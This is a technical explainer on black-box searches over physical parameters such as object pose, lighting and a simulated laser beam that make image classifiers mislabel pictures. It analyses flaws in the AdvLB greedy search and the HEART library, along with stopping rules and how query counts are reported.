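# Searching physical parameters for adversarial examples, and why local search gets stuck

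## What is searched and what counts as success

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what the picture shows. Modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. Since about 2013, researchers have deliberately looked for their mistakes by taking a picture that the classifier labels correctly and changing it a little until the label is wrong. Most change the pixels directly. Some instead change the physical quantities that determine the pixels, such as the pose of an object, the position of the camera or the colour of a lamp, and use the failures to judge how robust the classifier is. Simple search procedures frequently stop without finding a failure that exists elsewhere in the permitted range, even though there are often fewer than ten such quantities to search.

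### Confidence and adversarial examples

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, mainly tested Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each picture, the network gives every category a positive score. The category with the highest score is the predicted label. The score for the correct category is called the confidence, and the searches try to lower it. The 1,000 scores add up to 1, as probabilities do, but a score of 0.9 does not mean that the network is right nine times in ten. In the same experiments, which used just 30 objects, Inception-v3 gave scores of 0.7 or more to wrong labels from 797 categories.

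*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example as a changed input that looks similar to the original but that the classifier labels differently. Similarity is hard to test because nobody has a formula for what looks similar to a person. The usual convention is to measure how far the pixel values have moved and accept the new picture if the distance is below a small limit. This accepts faint noise but excludes other harmless changes. A person barely notices when a photograph is rotated by a few degrees, although the rotation may change a large share of the pixel values a great deal.

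### The objective

The searches share one problem statement:

minimise f_y(R(x, θ)) over θ, subject to θ_min ≤ θ ≤ θ_max

- x is the starting input. It is a photograph when the search alters an existing picture, and a description of a three-dimensional scene when the search renders a new one. Everything in x stays fixed.
- θ (theta) is the parameter vector, the list of quantities that the search may change.
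- R is the image-formation function: a renderer, a simulator or an image transformation that turns x and θ into the picture the classifier receives.
- y is the correct label, and f_y is the confidence.
- θ_min and θ_max are the bounds, one lower and one upper limit for each entry of θ.

Each evaluation of f_y on one picture is a query, and the effort of a search is usually measured in queries. Duan, Mao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Laser Beam*, write the objective in almost this form, with θ describing a simulated beam of light. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, describe the same chain as a path from a physical space to an image space to an output space, and a pixel attack starts from the image space.

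Searching physical parameters involves far fewer variables than searching pixels. A pixel attack treats every colour value as a separate variable, so a 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 and a 299 × 299 one has 268,203. Engstrom and colleagues search over 3 variables, an angle of rotation, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. An attack with a laser beam has 5, and one that changes the pose of a rigid object has 6. *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) describes a rendered scene with 10 numbers for the camera and 11 for each light, so a scene with one to four lights has between 21 and 54.

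Having fewer variables also limits how the image can change. Turning up a lamp brightens a whole side of an object, and no lamp setting brightens one pixel while darkening its neighbour. In tests by Zeng and colleagues on rendered objects, direct pixel changes fooled AlexNet, an older classifier, every time. Changes to illumination alone fooled it 29.6% of the time, and changes to material 18.9%. Part of that gap probably comes from the comparison's limit on pixel changes, 18 intensity levels out of 255, which suits faint noise much better than lighting.

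A physical search can also have many variables. The illumination in that experiment was a map with a separate intensity for every direction. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) moves the individual corner points of an object's surface mesh, and its renderer can handle more than 100,000 variables. *CAPAA* (2025) optimises an entire picture to project onto a scene, so it has as many variables as a pixel attack. The short lists of variables come from choosing a simple description of what can change, such as "one straight beam" or "one rigid object".

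### Three families of parameter space

The short descriptions fall into three families, and the bounds do a somewhat different job in each.

The simplest family transforms an existing image. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on a 32 × 32 image and 24 on a 299 × 299 one. These limits are meant to keep the new image visually similar to the original. Shifting an image cuts off a strip at its edge, which might contain what the classifier needed. But the classifiers still failed when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the tests on images with a wide black border, which kept everything in frame.

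A second family adds light to an existing image. Duan and colleagues draw the beam as a straight coloured line and add its colour values to those of the photograph. The five parameters are wavelength, angle, intercept (where the line crosses the vertical axis), width and intensity. The bounds keep the wavelength within visible light and stop the beam from covering the object, but they don't keep the image similar to the original, since anyone can see a bright stripe. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing these bounds, because it can change considerably with them. When Duan and colleagues varied only the width, up to a cap of 40 pixels (at most a tenth of the picture), the success rate rose from 30.8% for a beam one pixel wide to 47.7% at the cap.

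*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) applies the same formulation to a robot-control model that works from camera images. Here θ contains a spotlight's settings, including height, beam angle and colour, with bounds based on what a real lamp can safely do.

The third family renders a new scene instead of starting from a photograph. Alcorn and colleagues vary three rotations and three translations of an object. Their bounds keep the object's centre inside the camera's frame but otherwise allow almost any pose, including an upside-down school bus. In their best-known result, the classifier mislabelled about 97% of randomly drawn poses for the median object. The wide bounds affect this figure because they include poses far from the camera, where the object looks small, and the correct classifications cluster at close range. A tighter bound on distance would presumably have lowered the figure.

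Madan and colleagues trained their own classifiers on about half a million rendered images, drawing camera and light settings uniformly from fixed ranges. They then searched only inside those ranges, so any failure they find is on the kind of image the classifier was trained on, and an unfamiliar viewpoint cannot explain it.

Setting a separate limit for each parameter seems crude, but there is no obvious replacement. Zeng and colleagues note that physical parameters have different units and ranges, so a single threshold for all of them has no clear meaning. They limited the change in the rendered image instead. Even well-chosen limits may allow pictures whose correct answer has changed. *VisualJevBench* (2026), a benchmark of models that answer questions about images, therefore separately discards any manipulation that changes the correct answer, makes it ambiguous or removes the evidence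 for it, and audits a sample of the successful attacks for the same faults. A search over poses or lights needs a similar check, because minimisation alone does not rule out pictures in which the object has become unrecognisable.

### Access and goals

The choice of search method depends on what the searcher can observe. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the design of the model. In a black-box attack, the searcher has little or no such knowledge and can at most send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. NIST further divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, which receive the confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, which receive only the final label. The objective above needs scores, because with labels alone every correctly labelled picture looks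 equally good and the search cannot tell which is closer to being misclassified.

The gradient is the direction in which the confidence changes fastest. White-box access lets a searcher compute it with respect to the pixels. To compute it with respect to the physical parameters θ, the searcher must also know how the pixels change with θ, which standard renderers do not supply. A laboratory with full access to its own model may therefore still end up using a method that only queries the model.

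The objective above is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted search picks a particular wrong label t and tries to make the classifier output it, usually by raising f_t. Alcorn and colleagues formulate their search this way. The targeted goal is harder in the sense that every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not vice versa. Duan and colleagues note that ordinary noise may cause a misclassification in a physical trial, so an untargeted misclassification is weaker evidence of a successful attack unless the experiment controls for such noise. A particular wrong label that appears repeatedly is harder to attribute to chance.

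### Lower confidence and a changed label

An untargeted search minimises the confidence but succeeds when the label changes, and the two are only loosely related. Suppose a classifier has three classes, the picture shows a cat, and the search must choose between two settings of θ.

| | Cat (correct) | Fox | Dog | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting picture | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | cat |
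| Candidate A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | fox |
| Candidate B | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | cat |

Only candidate A is an adversarial example, but a search that ranks candidates by the classifier's confidence in the correct class puts B first, because 0.36 is lower than 0.45. The label changes only when another class scores higher than the correct one. In B, the lost confidence is split between two other classes, and neither has gained enough to do so.

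If the model's confidence in the original class is above one half, no other class can have a higher confidence, so the predicted label has not changed. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher confidence, so the label has changed. Between those values, either outcome is possible. This uncertain range runs from 0.33 to 0.5 with three classes and from 0.001 to 0.5 with 1,000 classes.

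Real classifiers' scores often fall in the band. After Liu and colleagues changed the lighting on a rendered T-shirt, the classifier's top answer was "miniskirt" at 28%, with "T-shirt" at 21%. For the random poses that Alcorn and colleagues tested, the typical top score was 0.41 when the label was correct and 0.21 when it was wrong, so the top label is often correct with a score below one half. For this reason Duan and colleagues, like Madan and colleagues, use confidence to rank candidates but check the label to decide whether the search has succeeded.

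One could instead minimise the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, which turns negative exactly when the label changes. Liu and colleagues use a similar cost function. It combines two cross-entropy terms (the cross-entropy of a class is minus the logarithm of its score), and with a target class t it simplifies to log f_y − log f_t, which is negative exactly when t scores higher than the correct class. Without a target it reduces to log f_y, so the search again just lowers confidence in the correct class.

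The usual summary over a whole test set is the success rate, the share of initially correct inputs for which the search finds a misclassification within its budget. Duan and colleagues and Madan and colleagues both use this measure. Engstrom and colleagues instead report the remaining accuracy over all test images, including those the classifier got wrong from the start. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the search has found misclassifications for 60 of every 80 initially correct images, a success rate of 75%.

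### Minimising confidence and maximising loss

Engstrom and colleagues also state their problem as maximising the classifier's loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a classifier, this is normally the cross-entropy, −log f_y, where f_y is the confidence in the correct class. A confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a confidence of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Because the loss rises whenever the confidence falls, the θ with the lowest confidence is also the θ with the highest loss. Likewise, a local minimum of confidence, a point that no nearby point improves on although a better one exists elsewhere, is a local maximum of loss. Papers may therefore describe the same stuck search as being in a valley or on a hill, depending on which quantity they use.

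A method that only compares candidates makes the same choices whether it minimises confidence or maximises loss, since both put the candidates in the same order. A gradient method moves in the same direction under both, but its step size can differ because the slope of the loss is, up to sign, the slope of the confidence divided by the confidence. This equivalence holds only for a single image. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* looks for one spotlight setting that works across many episodes, so it has to average a score over them. Average confidence and average loss can favour different settings, because the loss grows without limit as confidence approaches zero and one extreme failure can then outweigh several mild ones.

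## Greedy search, worked through on a simulated laser beam

A greedy search makes a small change to its current solution, keeps the change if the score is no worse, and otherwise discards it. Duan and colleagues use one to find a beam of light that makes a classifier mislabel a photograph. Their method, AdvLB, has at most five parameters and a 19-line listing, so a reader can check every decision by hand. The listing contains a few mistakes that change how the search behaves. A public library that implements the method avoids one of them but adds another.

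### Drawing the beam

The program draws the beam as a straight line across the photograph. If u counts pixels from the left edge and v counts them vertically, the line is

v = tan(r) · u + b

where r is the angle and b the intercept. The distance of a pixel from this line is

d = |tan(r) · u − v + b| / √(1 + tan²(r))

and it determines how much light the pixel receives. With w for the beam's width:

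- Up to w/2 from the line, the pixel gets the beam's full colour.
- From w/2 to 5w, the colour fades with the square of the distance, so it is a hundred times fainter at the outer limit than at the inner one.
- Beyond 5w there is no light.

A conversion function turns the beam's wavelength, between 380 and 750 nanometres, into red, green and blue values. The program adds these to the photograph's own values and caps each total at 255. A pixel of (120, 90, 60) under a pure green beam of (0, 255, 0) becomes (120, 255, 60), because its green total, 345, is capped. A white pixel stays white under any beam because its values are already 255.

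The formula does not quite match the description around it. Duan and colleagues explain the fading as light losing brightness as it travels, which would dim the beam along its length. But d measures distance across the beam, so the simulated beam is equally bright along its whole length. The formula also omits the intensity parameter. Their experiments on single parameters hold intensity at 1.0, and their conclusion lists optimising it as future work, so the reported searches probably varied only the other four quantities.

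Describing a line by angle and intercept also rules out some beams. In the experiment on beam position, the angle runs from 0° to 180° and the intercept from 0 to 400. On a picture 400 pixels across, a beam at 80° rises 5.67 pixels per column, so it leaves the picture within the first 71 columns. A beam at that angle through the centre would need an intercept of about −934, which is outside that range. This omission matters because, in the same experiment, beams that lit the centre of the picture were more likely to succeed.

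### From pixels to beams

The search comes from SimBA, an attack on pixels that Guo, Gardner and colleagues introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). SimBA starts from the unchanged photograph and repeatedly picks a random direction, which in the simplest version is one colour value of one pixel. It adds a fixed amount in that direction and queries the classifier. If the confidence falls, SimBA keeps the change. If it doesn't, SimBA tries subtracting the same amount, and if that fails too, it drops the direction and picks another. Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, because adding often works and no subtraction is needed.

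SimBA uses each direction only once, and all directions are at right angles to each other. The steps therefore cannot cancel out, and the total change to the image after T steps of size ε is at most √T · ε. With the published step size of 0.2 and a limit of 10,000 steps, the bound is 20.

Like SimBA, AdvLB picks a direction at random and can try it with either sign, but each direction is one unit of wavelength, angle, intercept, width or intensity. SimBA has 268,203 directions for a 299 × 299 colour picture and never has to reuse one, whereas AdvLB has to return to the same five with different step sizes. When Guo and colleagues tried random directions on ResNet-50, a classifier that AdvLB also targets, 73% of single-pixel directions lowered the confidence with one sign or the other, as did 98% of directions made of broad, smooth waves of brightness. SimBA can therefore lose one direction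 and still have many useful ones left. AdvLB has only ten moves for each step size, and the beam's parameters stop changing when all ten fail.

A one-unit change also has a different effect for each parameter. If a horizontal beam crosses a picture 400 pixels wide, turning it by 1° moves its far end by about 7 pixels, while raising its intercept by 1 moves the whole beam by 1 pixel. AdvLB multiplies the unit by a step size drawn at random from a set, but the paper doesn't list the values in that set, so it is hard to tell how well the steps suit each parameter.

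### The procedure and its acceptance rule

With the two signs written as separate attempts, the search runs as follows.

1. Query the classifier on the clean photograph and store its confidence in the correct class. This stored number is the record.
2. Draw a random beam within the bounds. It is the first incumbent.
3. Pick one parameter and one step size at random.
4. Add the step to that parameter of the incumbent, clip the result to the bounds and query the classifier. If the confidence is no higher than the record, the new beam becomes the incumbent and its confidence becomes the record.
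5. If the confidence is higher, subtract the step instead and apply the same rule.
6. If the classifier mislabels the picture with the incumbent beam, return that beam and stop.
7. Otherwise go back to 3, up to t_max times. Then go back to 2, up to k runs in all.

AdvLB's printed listing combines 4 and 5 into one line, θ′ ← θ ± q, with no loop over the signs, but it still has a "break" command after an accepted change. In SimBA's listing, that command exits the loop over plus and minus, and the search moves on to the next direction. In AdvLB's, it can only exit the loop over steps. Followed literally, the listing would end the run at the first accepted beam, before the label test, so the program would only ever check its random starting points. This is almost certainly a mistake in the listing, because the paper's text describes the search as set out above.

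The text and the listing also differ on ties. In the text, the beam changes if the confidence decreases, which is SimBA's rule. The listing also accepts equal confidence. Accepting ties lets the search move across a flat region, but it can make the search skip a candidate at the bounds. Suppose the width is already at its cap of 40 and the program tries to add 5. Clipping restores the width to 40, so the beam and its confidence are unchanged, and the program accepts the tie. It then moves on without trying a width of 35. With a strict inequality, the program would reject the unchanged beam and try the subtraction.

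### Five steps with invented numbers

All the numbers in this trace are invented. The model's confidence on the clean photograph is 0.90. The search starts from a random beam with a wavelength of 480 nm, an angle of 40°, an intercept of 120 and a width of 25. The width may not exceed 40.

| Step | Change tried | Confidence | Record before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | angle 40° → 50° | 0.81 | 0.90 | accept |
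| 2 | wavelength 480 → 500 nm | 0.84 | 0.81 | reject |
| 2 | wavelength 480 → 460 nm | 0.69 | 0.81 | accept |
| 3 | width 25 → 45, clipped to 40 | 0.55 | 0.69 | accept |
| 4 | intercept 120 → 130 | 0.58 | 0.55 | reject |
| 4 | intercept 120 → 110 | 0.56 | 0.55 | reject |
| 5 | angle 50° → 70° | 0.61 | 0.55 | reject |
| 5 | angle 50° → 30° | 0.37 | 0.55 | accept |

After the last change, another class scores 0.42, so the label is wrong and the search returns the beam. It has used nine queries, one on the clean photograph and eight on candidates.

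Step 1 may not have improved on the starting beam, because the record of 0.90 is the clean photograph's confidence and the program never queried the starting beam. If that beam had a confidence of 0.78, turning it to 50° raised the confidence, and the rule accepted the change anyway. SimBA avoids this problem because it starts from the clean photograph, so its first record is the confidence at its starting point. Once AdvLB accepts its first change, its record is always the incumbent's confidence.

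The same omission can lose a starting beam that already works. AdvLB tests the label of the starting beam only if its first step fails in both directions. If the first step succeeds, the program replaces the starting beam without testing it. This probably matters little when steps are small, since a beam close to a successful one will usually succeed too. One extra query per run, on the starting beam, would fix both problems.

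### When the record carries over between runs

Duan and colleagues found that a single run often got stuck, so AdvLB restarts from up to k random beams. The listing sets the best confidence on its first line, before the loop over restarts, and never resets it, so a later run can move only if it matches or beats the best confidence from all the earlier runs.

HEART (2024), an open-source library whose laser attack extends the one in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module, instead gives every run the clean photograph's confidence. A poor start in the second run is therefore compared with that confidence, not with the confidence at the end of the first run.

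Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clean confidence is 0.90 and the first run lowers it to 0.22 before running out of steps. The label is still correct because the remaining 0.78 is spread over many classes, none above 0.22. The second run starts from a new beam with a confidence of 0.70, and three steps from there lead to a misclassification.

| Beam in the second run | Confidence | Record carried over | Record reset |
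|---|---|---|---|
| A, one step from the start | 0.60 | reject, 0.60 > 0.22 | accept, 0.60 < 0.90 |
| B, one step from A | 0.45 | out of reach | accept, 0.45 < 0.60 |
| C, one step from B | 0.28, label wrong | out of reach | accept, success |

With the carried-over record, the second run stays at its starting beam unless a single step takes the confidence to 0.22 or lower. Even if a step landed on C, the program would reject it because 0.28 is higher than 0.22, and it would not test C's label because it tests only the incumbent's. C changes the label despite having a higher confidence than the first run's record, which is possible because a lower confidence does not guarantee a changed label.

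The record can only fall, so the condition never loosens from one run to the next. After a run that narrowly fails, the remaining runs do little more than test random starting beams. If t_max were 100, a frozen run would use up to 200 queries on candidates it rejects and produce only one useful label test.

It is unclear which rule produced the published results. The success rate rose as Duan and colleagues added restarts, but that would happen under either rule, since even a frozen run tests one new random beam. Their repository, *Code and model for "Adversarial Laser Beam"* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2021), includes a script that runs the attack. The repository's instructions do not mention the reset, so only the code can show which rule they used.

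It is best to reset the record to the confidence of the new starting beam. Resetting it to the clean confidence is better than carrying it over, but keeps the problem from step 1 of the trace.

### A label test on the wrong beam

| | SimBA | AdvLB as printed | HEART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a run | clean photograph | random beam | random beam |
| Record at the start of a later run | no restarts | lowest accepted so far | clean confidence |
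| Accepts equal confidence | no | yes | yes |
| Picture whose label it tests | current picture | incumbent | last candidate |

The last row of the table matters most for anyone who uses HEART to measure robustness. At each step, the library tries the minus sign and then, if necessary, the plus sign. After each query, it stores the predicted label, overwriting the previous one. At the end of the step, it compares the last stored label with the correct one and, if they differ, returns the incumbent as a successful beam.

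This works whenever the library has just accepted a candidate, because the last candidate and the incumbent are then the same beam. If it has rejected both candidates, the stored label belongs to the plus candidate, and the beam it returns is the old incumbent. So it can return parameters that do not fool the model. An invented example with three classes is enough to show it:

| | Cat (correct) | Fox | Dog | Predicted label |
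|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | cat |
| Plus candidate | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | fox |

If the minus candidate has already failed, the library also rejects the plus candidate, because 0.45 is higher than 0.36. It then detects that "fox" differs from "cat" and returns the incumbent, which the classifier correctly labels as a cat.

The error can occur only when the record is below 0.5. A mislabelled picture always has a confidence below 0.5, so while the record is at least that high, the library accepts every mislabelled candidate and returns the right beam. The error never occurs with two classes and a correctly labelled photograph, but it easily could with 1,000 classes, because correct labels often score well below 0.5.

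The opposite mistake is also possible. If the minus sign produces the fox candidate, the library rejects it and queries the plus candidate. If that candidate is labeled "cat", the new label overwrites "fox", so the failure is lost and the search continues.

Nothing later in the code catches a false success. The library draws the returned beam onto the photograph without querying the classifier again, and it skips any remaining restarts for that picture. Counting every returned beam as a success therefore makes the measured success rate too high. Classifying the returned pictures again removes the false successes, but the rate may then be too low, because the search discarded a beam that worked and skipped the remaining restarts. According to the comments in HEART's code, the function adapts the greedy search of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to a different image format, so the original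 may well share the flaw.

Testing each candidate's label immediately, and returning that same candidate if the label is wrong, would prevent both mistakes. Minimising the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, would also prevent them. The margin is negative only when the label is wrong, so the acceptance rule could never reject a mislabelled candidate in favour of a correctly labelled incumbent. This would also reduce the harm from carrying over the record, because a failed run always leaves a margin of at least zero, and any mislabelled candidate found later would have a lower one.

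The margin may also guide the search better. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) discusses this for Square Attack, a pixel method that changes random square patches. Square Attack implicitly moves toward the nearest decision boundary, where another class's score passes the correct one's, when its objective is the margin, but drifts without this guidance when its objective is cross-entropy, which depends only on the correct class's score. AdvLB's objective has the same limitation, because it treats a fall in confidence the same whether the lost probability goes to one other class or is spread over a hundred.

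Two other details affect comparisons with the paper. The library's loop requests a new beam for each sign without passing on a step. If the beam generator draws a new random step each time, the minus and plus attempts are not opposite moves, and rejecting both does not show that a parameter is stuck in both directions. The settings in the documentation are also far from those of a serious test. One example allows 5 steps and 10 random starts, or at most 101 queries per picture, whereas AdvLB used 834 on average. It also allows a beam as wide as the whole picture, which is 32 pixels across.

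### One parameter at a time

AdvLB chooses a parameter at random at each step. A simple variant goes through the parameters in a fixed order. With four parameters and ten values for each, it tries ten wavelengths while the other parameters stay the same and keeps the best one. It then does the same for angle, intercept and width in turn. A full pass takes 40 queries, while trying every combination would take 10,000. The search can repeat the pass until nothing changes.

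This variant compares all ten values of a parameter before choosing, while AdvLB takes the first acceptable change it meets. It can therefore jump over a bad stretch of one parameter if a better value lies beyond it. Its weakness is that the best value of one parameter may depend on the others. An invented example with two colours and two angles shows the difficulty:

| Confidence | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|
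| Blue beam | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Yellow beam | 0.70 | 0.20 |

From the blue beam at 30°, changing the colour raises the confidence to 0.70 and changing the angle raises it to 0.65, so the search rejects both and never finds the yellow beam at 60°. Changing the order of the parameters doesn't help, and AdvLB's random order fails too, because each step changes only one parameter. The order does matter when the search starts from either of the other two beams. From the yellow beam at 30°, changing the angle first lowers the confidence to 0.20, but changing the colour first lowers it only to 0.60 and leaves the search stuck at the blue beam at 30°.

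The parameters of a real beam may well interact like this. Duan and colleagues compared four wavelengths and found 580 nm, a yellow, the most effective, fooling the classifier on 58.9% of pictures, compared with 34.0% at 380 nm. They kept the beam at 45°, with an intercept of 0 and a width of 20, so we don't know whether yellow is also best elsewhere in the picture. Their examples suggest that the best colour depends on the subject. A yellow beam made the classifier label a king snake as corn, and a blue one made it label a loggerhead turtle as a jellyfish. A search that fixes the wavelength first, at an arbitrary angle, could easily choose a colour that suits only that angle. A second pass might correct the choice, but only if changing the colour alone lowers the confidence.

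Both versions are greedy, so they cannot accept a worse point to reach a better one. In step 4 of the trace, raising the intercept from 120 to 130 increased the confidence from 0.55 to 0.58. Suppose an intercept of 150 would have given 0.30. Three steps of 10 cannot reach it, because the search rejects the first step however large t_max is. A single step of 30 would reach it, if the set of step sizes contains one. Otherwise the search has to start from another beam, or first change some other parameter so that an intercept of 130 is no longer worse.

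## Rules for stopping a search

A greedy search that has no improving moves left keeps proposing and rejecting changes until a stopping rule ends it. The rule affects which parameters the search returns, how many queries it uses and how often it succeeds.

### Rules in published searches

AdvLB stops when its best beam so far changes the label, or after t_max steps. Duan and colleagues don't give a value for t_max. CMA-Search, the evolutionary method of Madan and colleagues, tests a batch of candidates at each iteration and stops at the first misclassification or after 15 iterations. They allowed 1,500 iterations on a simpler task, where the inputs were lists of numbers and needed no rendering. Alcorn and colleagues ran gradient descent on an object's pose for exactly 100 steps, even if a run reached the target label earlier.

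A grid search stops when it has tried every point on its list. Alcorn and colleagues used a similar rule to choose starting poses. They rendered 10 random poses at each of 30 evenly spaced depths and kept the one that gave the target class the highest probability. Unlike a search that stops at its first failure, a completed grid search can show how much of the range causes failures, but it gives no information about settings between the points it tried.

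Limits counted in steps are hard to compare because the number of queries per step varies between methods. Stating the limit in queries avoids this problem. An AdvLB step takes one or two queries. A gradient step in the pose study takes at least 18, because it evaluates the loss on both sides of the current value for each of nine numbers. At that rate, 100 steps take at least 1,800 queries. An iteration of CMA-Search takes one query per candidate in the batch.

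### Stopping at the first changed label

Stopping at the first failure saves queries, and it suits a search for the smallest change that causes a failure. But a search that takes small steps will usually stop just past the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier mislabels a photograph whenever the beam's angle is between 18° and 30.4°. A search that comes down from 40° in steps of 1° stops at 30°, where setting the beam half a degree too high restores the correct label. At 24°, the angle could be off by 6° either way and the classifier would still mislabel the photograph.

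The search could instead continue for a fixed number of queries after its first success and keep the candidate with the lowest margin. But a low margin does not guarantee a wide failing region, so it is better to test the neighbouring settings directly. Duan and colleagues do something similar for their physical trials, running the search on a batch of rotated, shifted or noisy copies of the photograph to obtain a range of effective settings instead of a single point. Their outdoor trial on a stop sign used such a range and succeeded 77.43% of the time. They report no matching trial with a single setting, so it is unclear how much the range helped.

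Stopping at the first failure also means that the reported distance may not be the distance to the nearest failure. For the classifier ResNet18, Madan and colleagues report an average change of 1.83% in camera position between the original image and the misclassified one, but closer failures may exist.

### Step limits and stalled runs

A step limit caps the computation, but reaching it doesn't show whether more steps would have helped. For example, two runs might both end at a confidence of 0.40 after 100 steps. One has not improved since step 30, while the other fell from 0.46 in its last ten steps. The first probably needs a new starting point and the second is worth continuing, yet both count as failures in a success rate.

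Recording the best confidence and the step at which it last improved would distinguish the two cases. Alcorn and colleagues recorded the highest target probability in each run, as well as whether the run reached the target. After a failed search, HEART returns only the original photograph, without any parameters, so the user cannot tell a near miss from a run that made no progress.

A search can also stop after a set number of steps without improvement. The number has to be large enough for the search to try most of its moves. Suppose a search has four parameters and five step sizes, which makes 20 combinations. At each step, it picks one combination at random and tries both signs. If only one combination would lower the confidence, the search has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing it in 20 steps, and just under a 5% chance of missing it in 60. Going through the combinations in shuffled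 order, without repeats, would find it within 20 steps.

The stopping rule must also define improvement. If the search accepts ties, as in AdvLB's listing, an accepted tie should not reset the count, or a run could continue indefinitely across a flat region. Very small improvements cause a similar problem, so it makes sense to require a minimum decrease before resetting the count.

### What a step-size rule guarantees

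A search that can shorten its steps can use a stopping rule with some theoretical support. *Optimization by Direct Search* (Kolda, Lewis and Torczon, 2003) reviews methods that minimise a function by comparing its values, without computing derivatives. Its simplest example is compass search, which tries a step up and a step down in each parameter and moves if the function's value falls. If no step lowers the value, the search halves the step size and tries again. It stops when the step size falls below a chosen tolerance.

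When every step fails, the function cannot be very steep at the current point. Suppose its slope in one parameter is g, and that this slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. A downhill step of size Δ then changes the function by at most

−|g|Δ + MΔ²/2

If the step failed to lower the function, this quantity cannot be negative, so |g| ≤ MΔ/2. Halving the step therefore halves the largest slope the search could have missed. *On the Local Convergence of Pattern Search* (Dolan, Lewis and Torczon, 2000) gives the same kind of justification for stopping when the step becomes small.

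This result doesn't rule out a much lower point elsewhere, because the slope can be near zero at a local minimum or in a flat region. In this theory, "global convergence" means that such results hold from any starting point, not that the search finds the global minimum. M is also unknown for a renderer followed by a neural network, so we can't convert a tolerance of 0.01 into a particular slope.

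The guarantee also needs a smooth function, and Kolda and colleagues show how it fails without one. Take f(x) = (x − 1)² except at x = 0, where f is 5. The minimum is at 1. Compass search starts at −1 with a step of 1, tries 0 and rejects it because 5 is higher than 4. It halves the step and moves to −0.5, from which the next step again lands on 0. It continues to −0.25, −0.125 and so on, approaching 0 without crossing it. The step eventually falls below any tolerance, although the function still slopes steeply down towards 1. Starting at −1.1 avoids this because the search never tries exactly 0. Discontinuities that arise in practice can be harder to avoid. AdvLB's simulated beam has one, since its light drops abruptly to zero at five widths from the line.

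A sharp crease can have the same effect even when the function has no jumps. Kolda and colleagues use

f(x₁, x₂) = ½ max{(x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ + 1)², (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 1)²}

which has its minimum, 1, at the origin. At (½, ½) its value is 1.25, and a small diagonal step towards the origin lowers it. But a step of any size in x₁ alone or x₂ alone raises it, so compass search shrinks its steps to nothing and stops there. This matters for the margin, which depends on the highest score among the wrong classes and so has a crease wherever two of them tie for it.

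For physical parameters, the tolerance also depends on units. A step of 1 could mean a degree of rotation or a nanometre of wavelength, and the two need not be equally small. Kolda and colleagues describe variants that keep a separate step length for each direction, which would allow a separate tolerance too. Bounds can also cause trouble if the search shortens a step to stay within them, since the step may then be short only because a limit is close. Compass search can still move along a limit on a single parameter by changing the others, but a search that moves in slanted directions may have no useful step left.

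### When a population collapses

Some searches track several points at once and stop when the points move very close together. In an evolutionary search, this means new candidates barely differ from one another. Madan and colleagues describe no such test for CMA-Search, only stopping at a misclassification or after 15 iterations.

When a population collapses, the search has stopped exploring but may not have reached a minimum. The clearest example in the review by Kolda and colleagues is the Nelder–Mead method. With two parameters, it keeps a triangle of points and repeatedly tries to replace the worst one. McKinnon constructed smooth, bowl-shaped functions on which the triangle flattens into a line at right angles to the steepest way down, and the points converge where the function still slopes. Rounding errors prevented this failure in his numerical tests, but there is other experimental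 evidence that the method fails in practice. According to Kolda and colleagues, many users think the easiest fix is to restart with a new triangle.

### Counting the queries of failed runs

The average number of queries depends heavily on how failed runs are counted. Suppose two searches each attack ten photographs, with a budget of 1,000 queries per photograph.

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
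| Successes | 8 | 5 |
| Average queries, successes only | 200 | 100 |
| Average queries, failures counted at 1,000 | 360 | 550 |

B looks twice as fast if the average leaves out failures, but A looks better if failures are counted at the full budget. Leaving them out favours a search that succeeds only on easy photographs. It also means that raising the budget can make the same search look slower, because late successes are added to the average. Counting failures makes the average depend on the budget, so the budget has to be reported too. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids both problems.

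The ambiguity affects the results of Duan and colleagues. After they retrained a ResNet-50 classifier with random simulated beams on about half of its training images, AdvLB's success rate fell from 95.1% to 77.2%, and its average number of queries rose from 834 to 2,576. They define queries as the number an attacker needs to succeed, which suggests but doesn't confirm that they left failed attacks out of the average.

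If they did leave them out, successful attacks on the retrained model took about three times as many queries. But suppose they counted failures at the full budget. Both averages would then fit a budget of about 10,090 queries with 357 queries per success on either model:

- original model: 0.951 × 357 + 0.049 × 10,090 ≈ 834
- retrained model: 0.772 × 357 + 0.228 × 10,090 ≈ 2,576

In that case, retraining would have protected more photographs without slowing the successful attacks. Other values are also possible, but the rise in queries could come entirely from the additional failures.

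### Long runs or many restarts

With a fixed budget, longer runs leave fewer queries for restarts. Suppose the budget for one photograph is 1,000 queries and the runs are independent. If a run of a given length succeeds with probability q, then at least one of m runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. The values of q below are invented.

| Queries per run | Number of runs | Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
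|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 500 | 2 | 44% | 69% |
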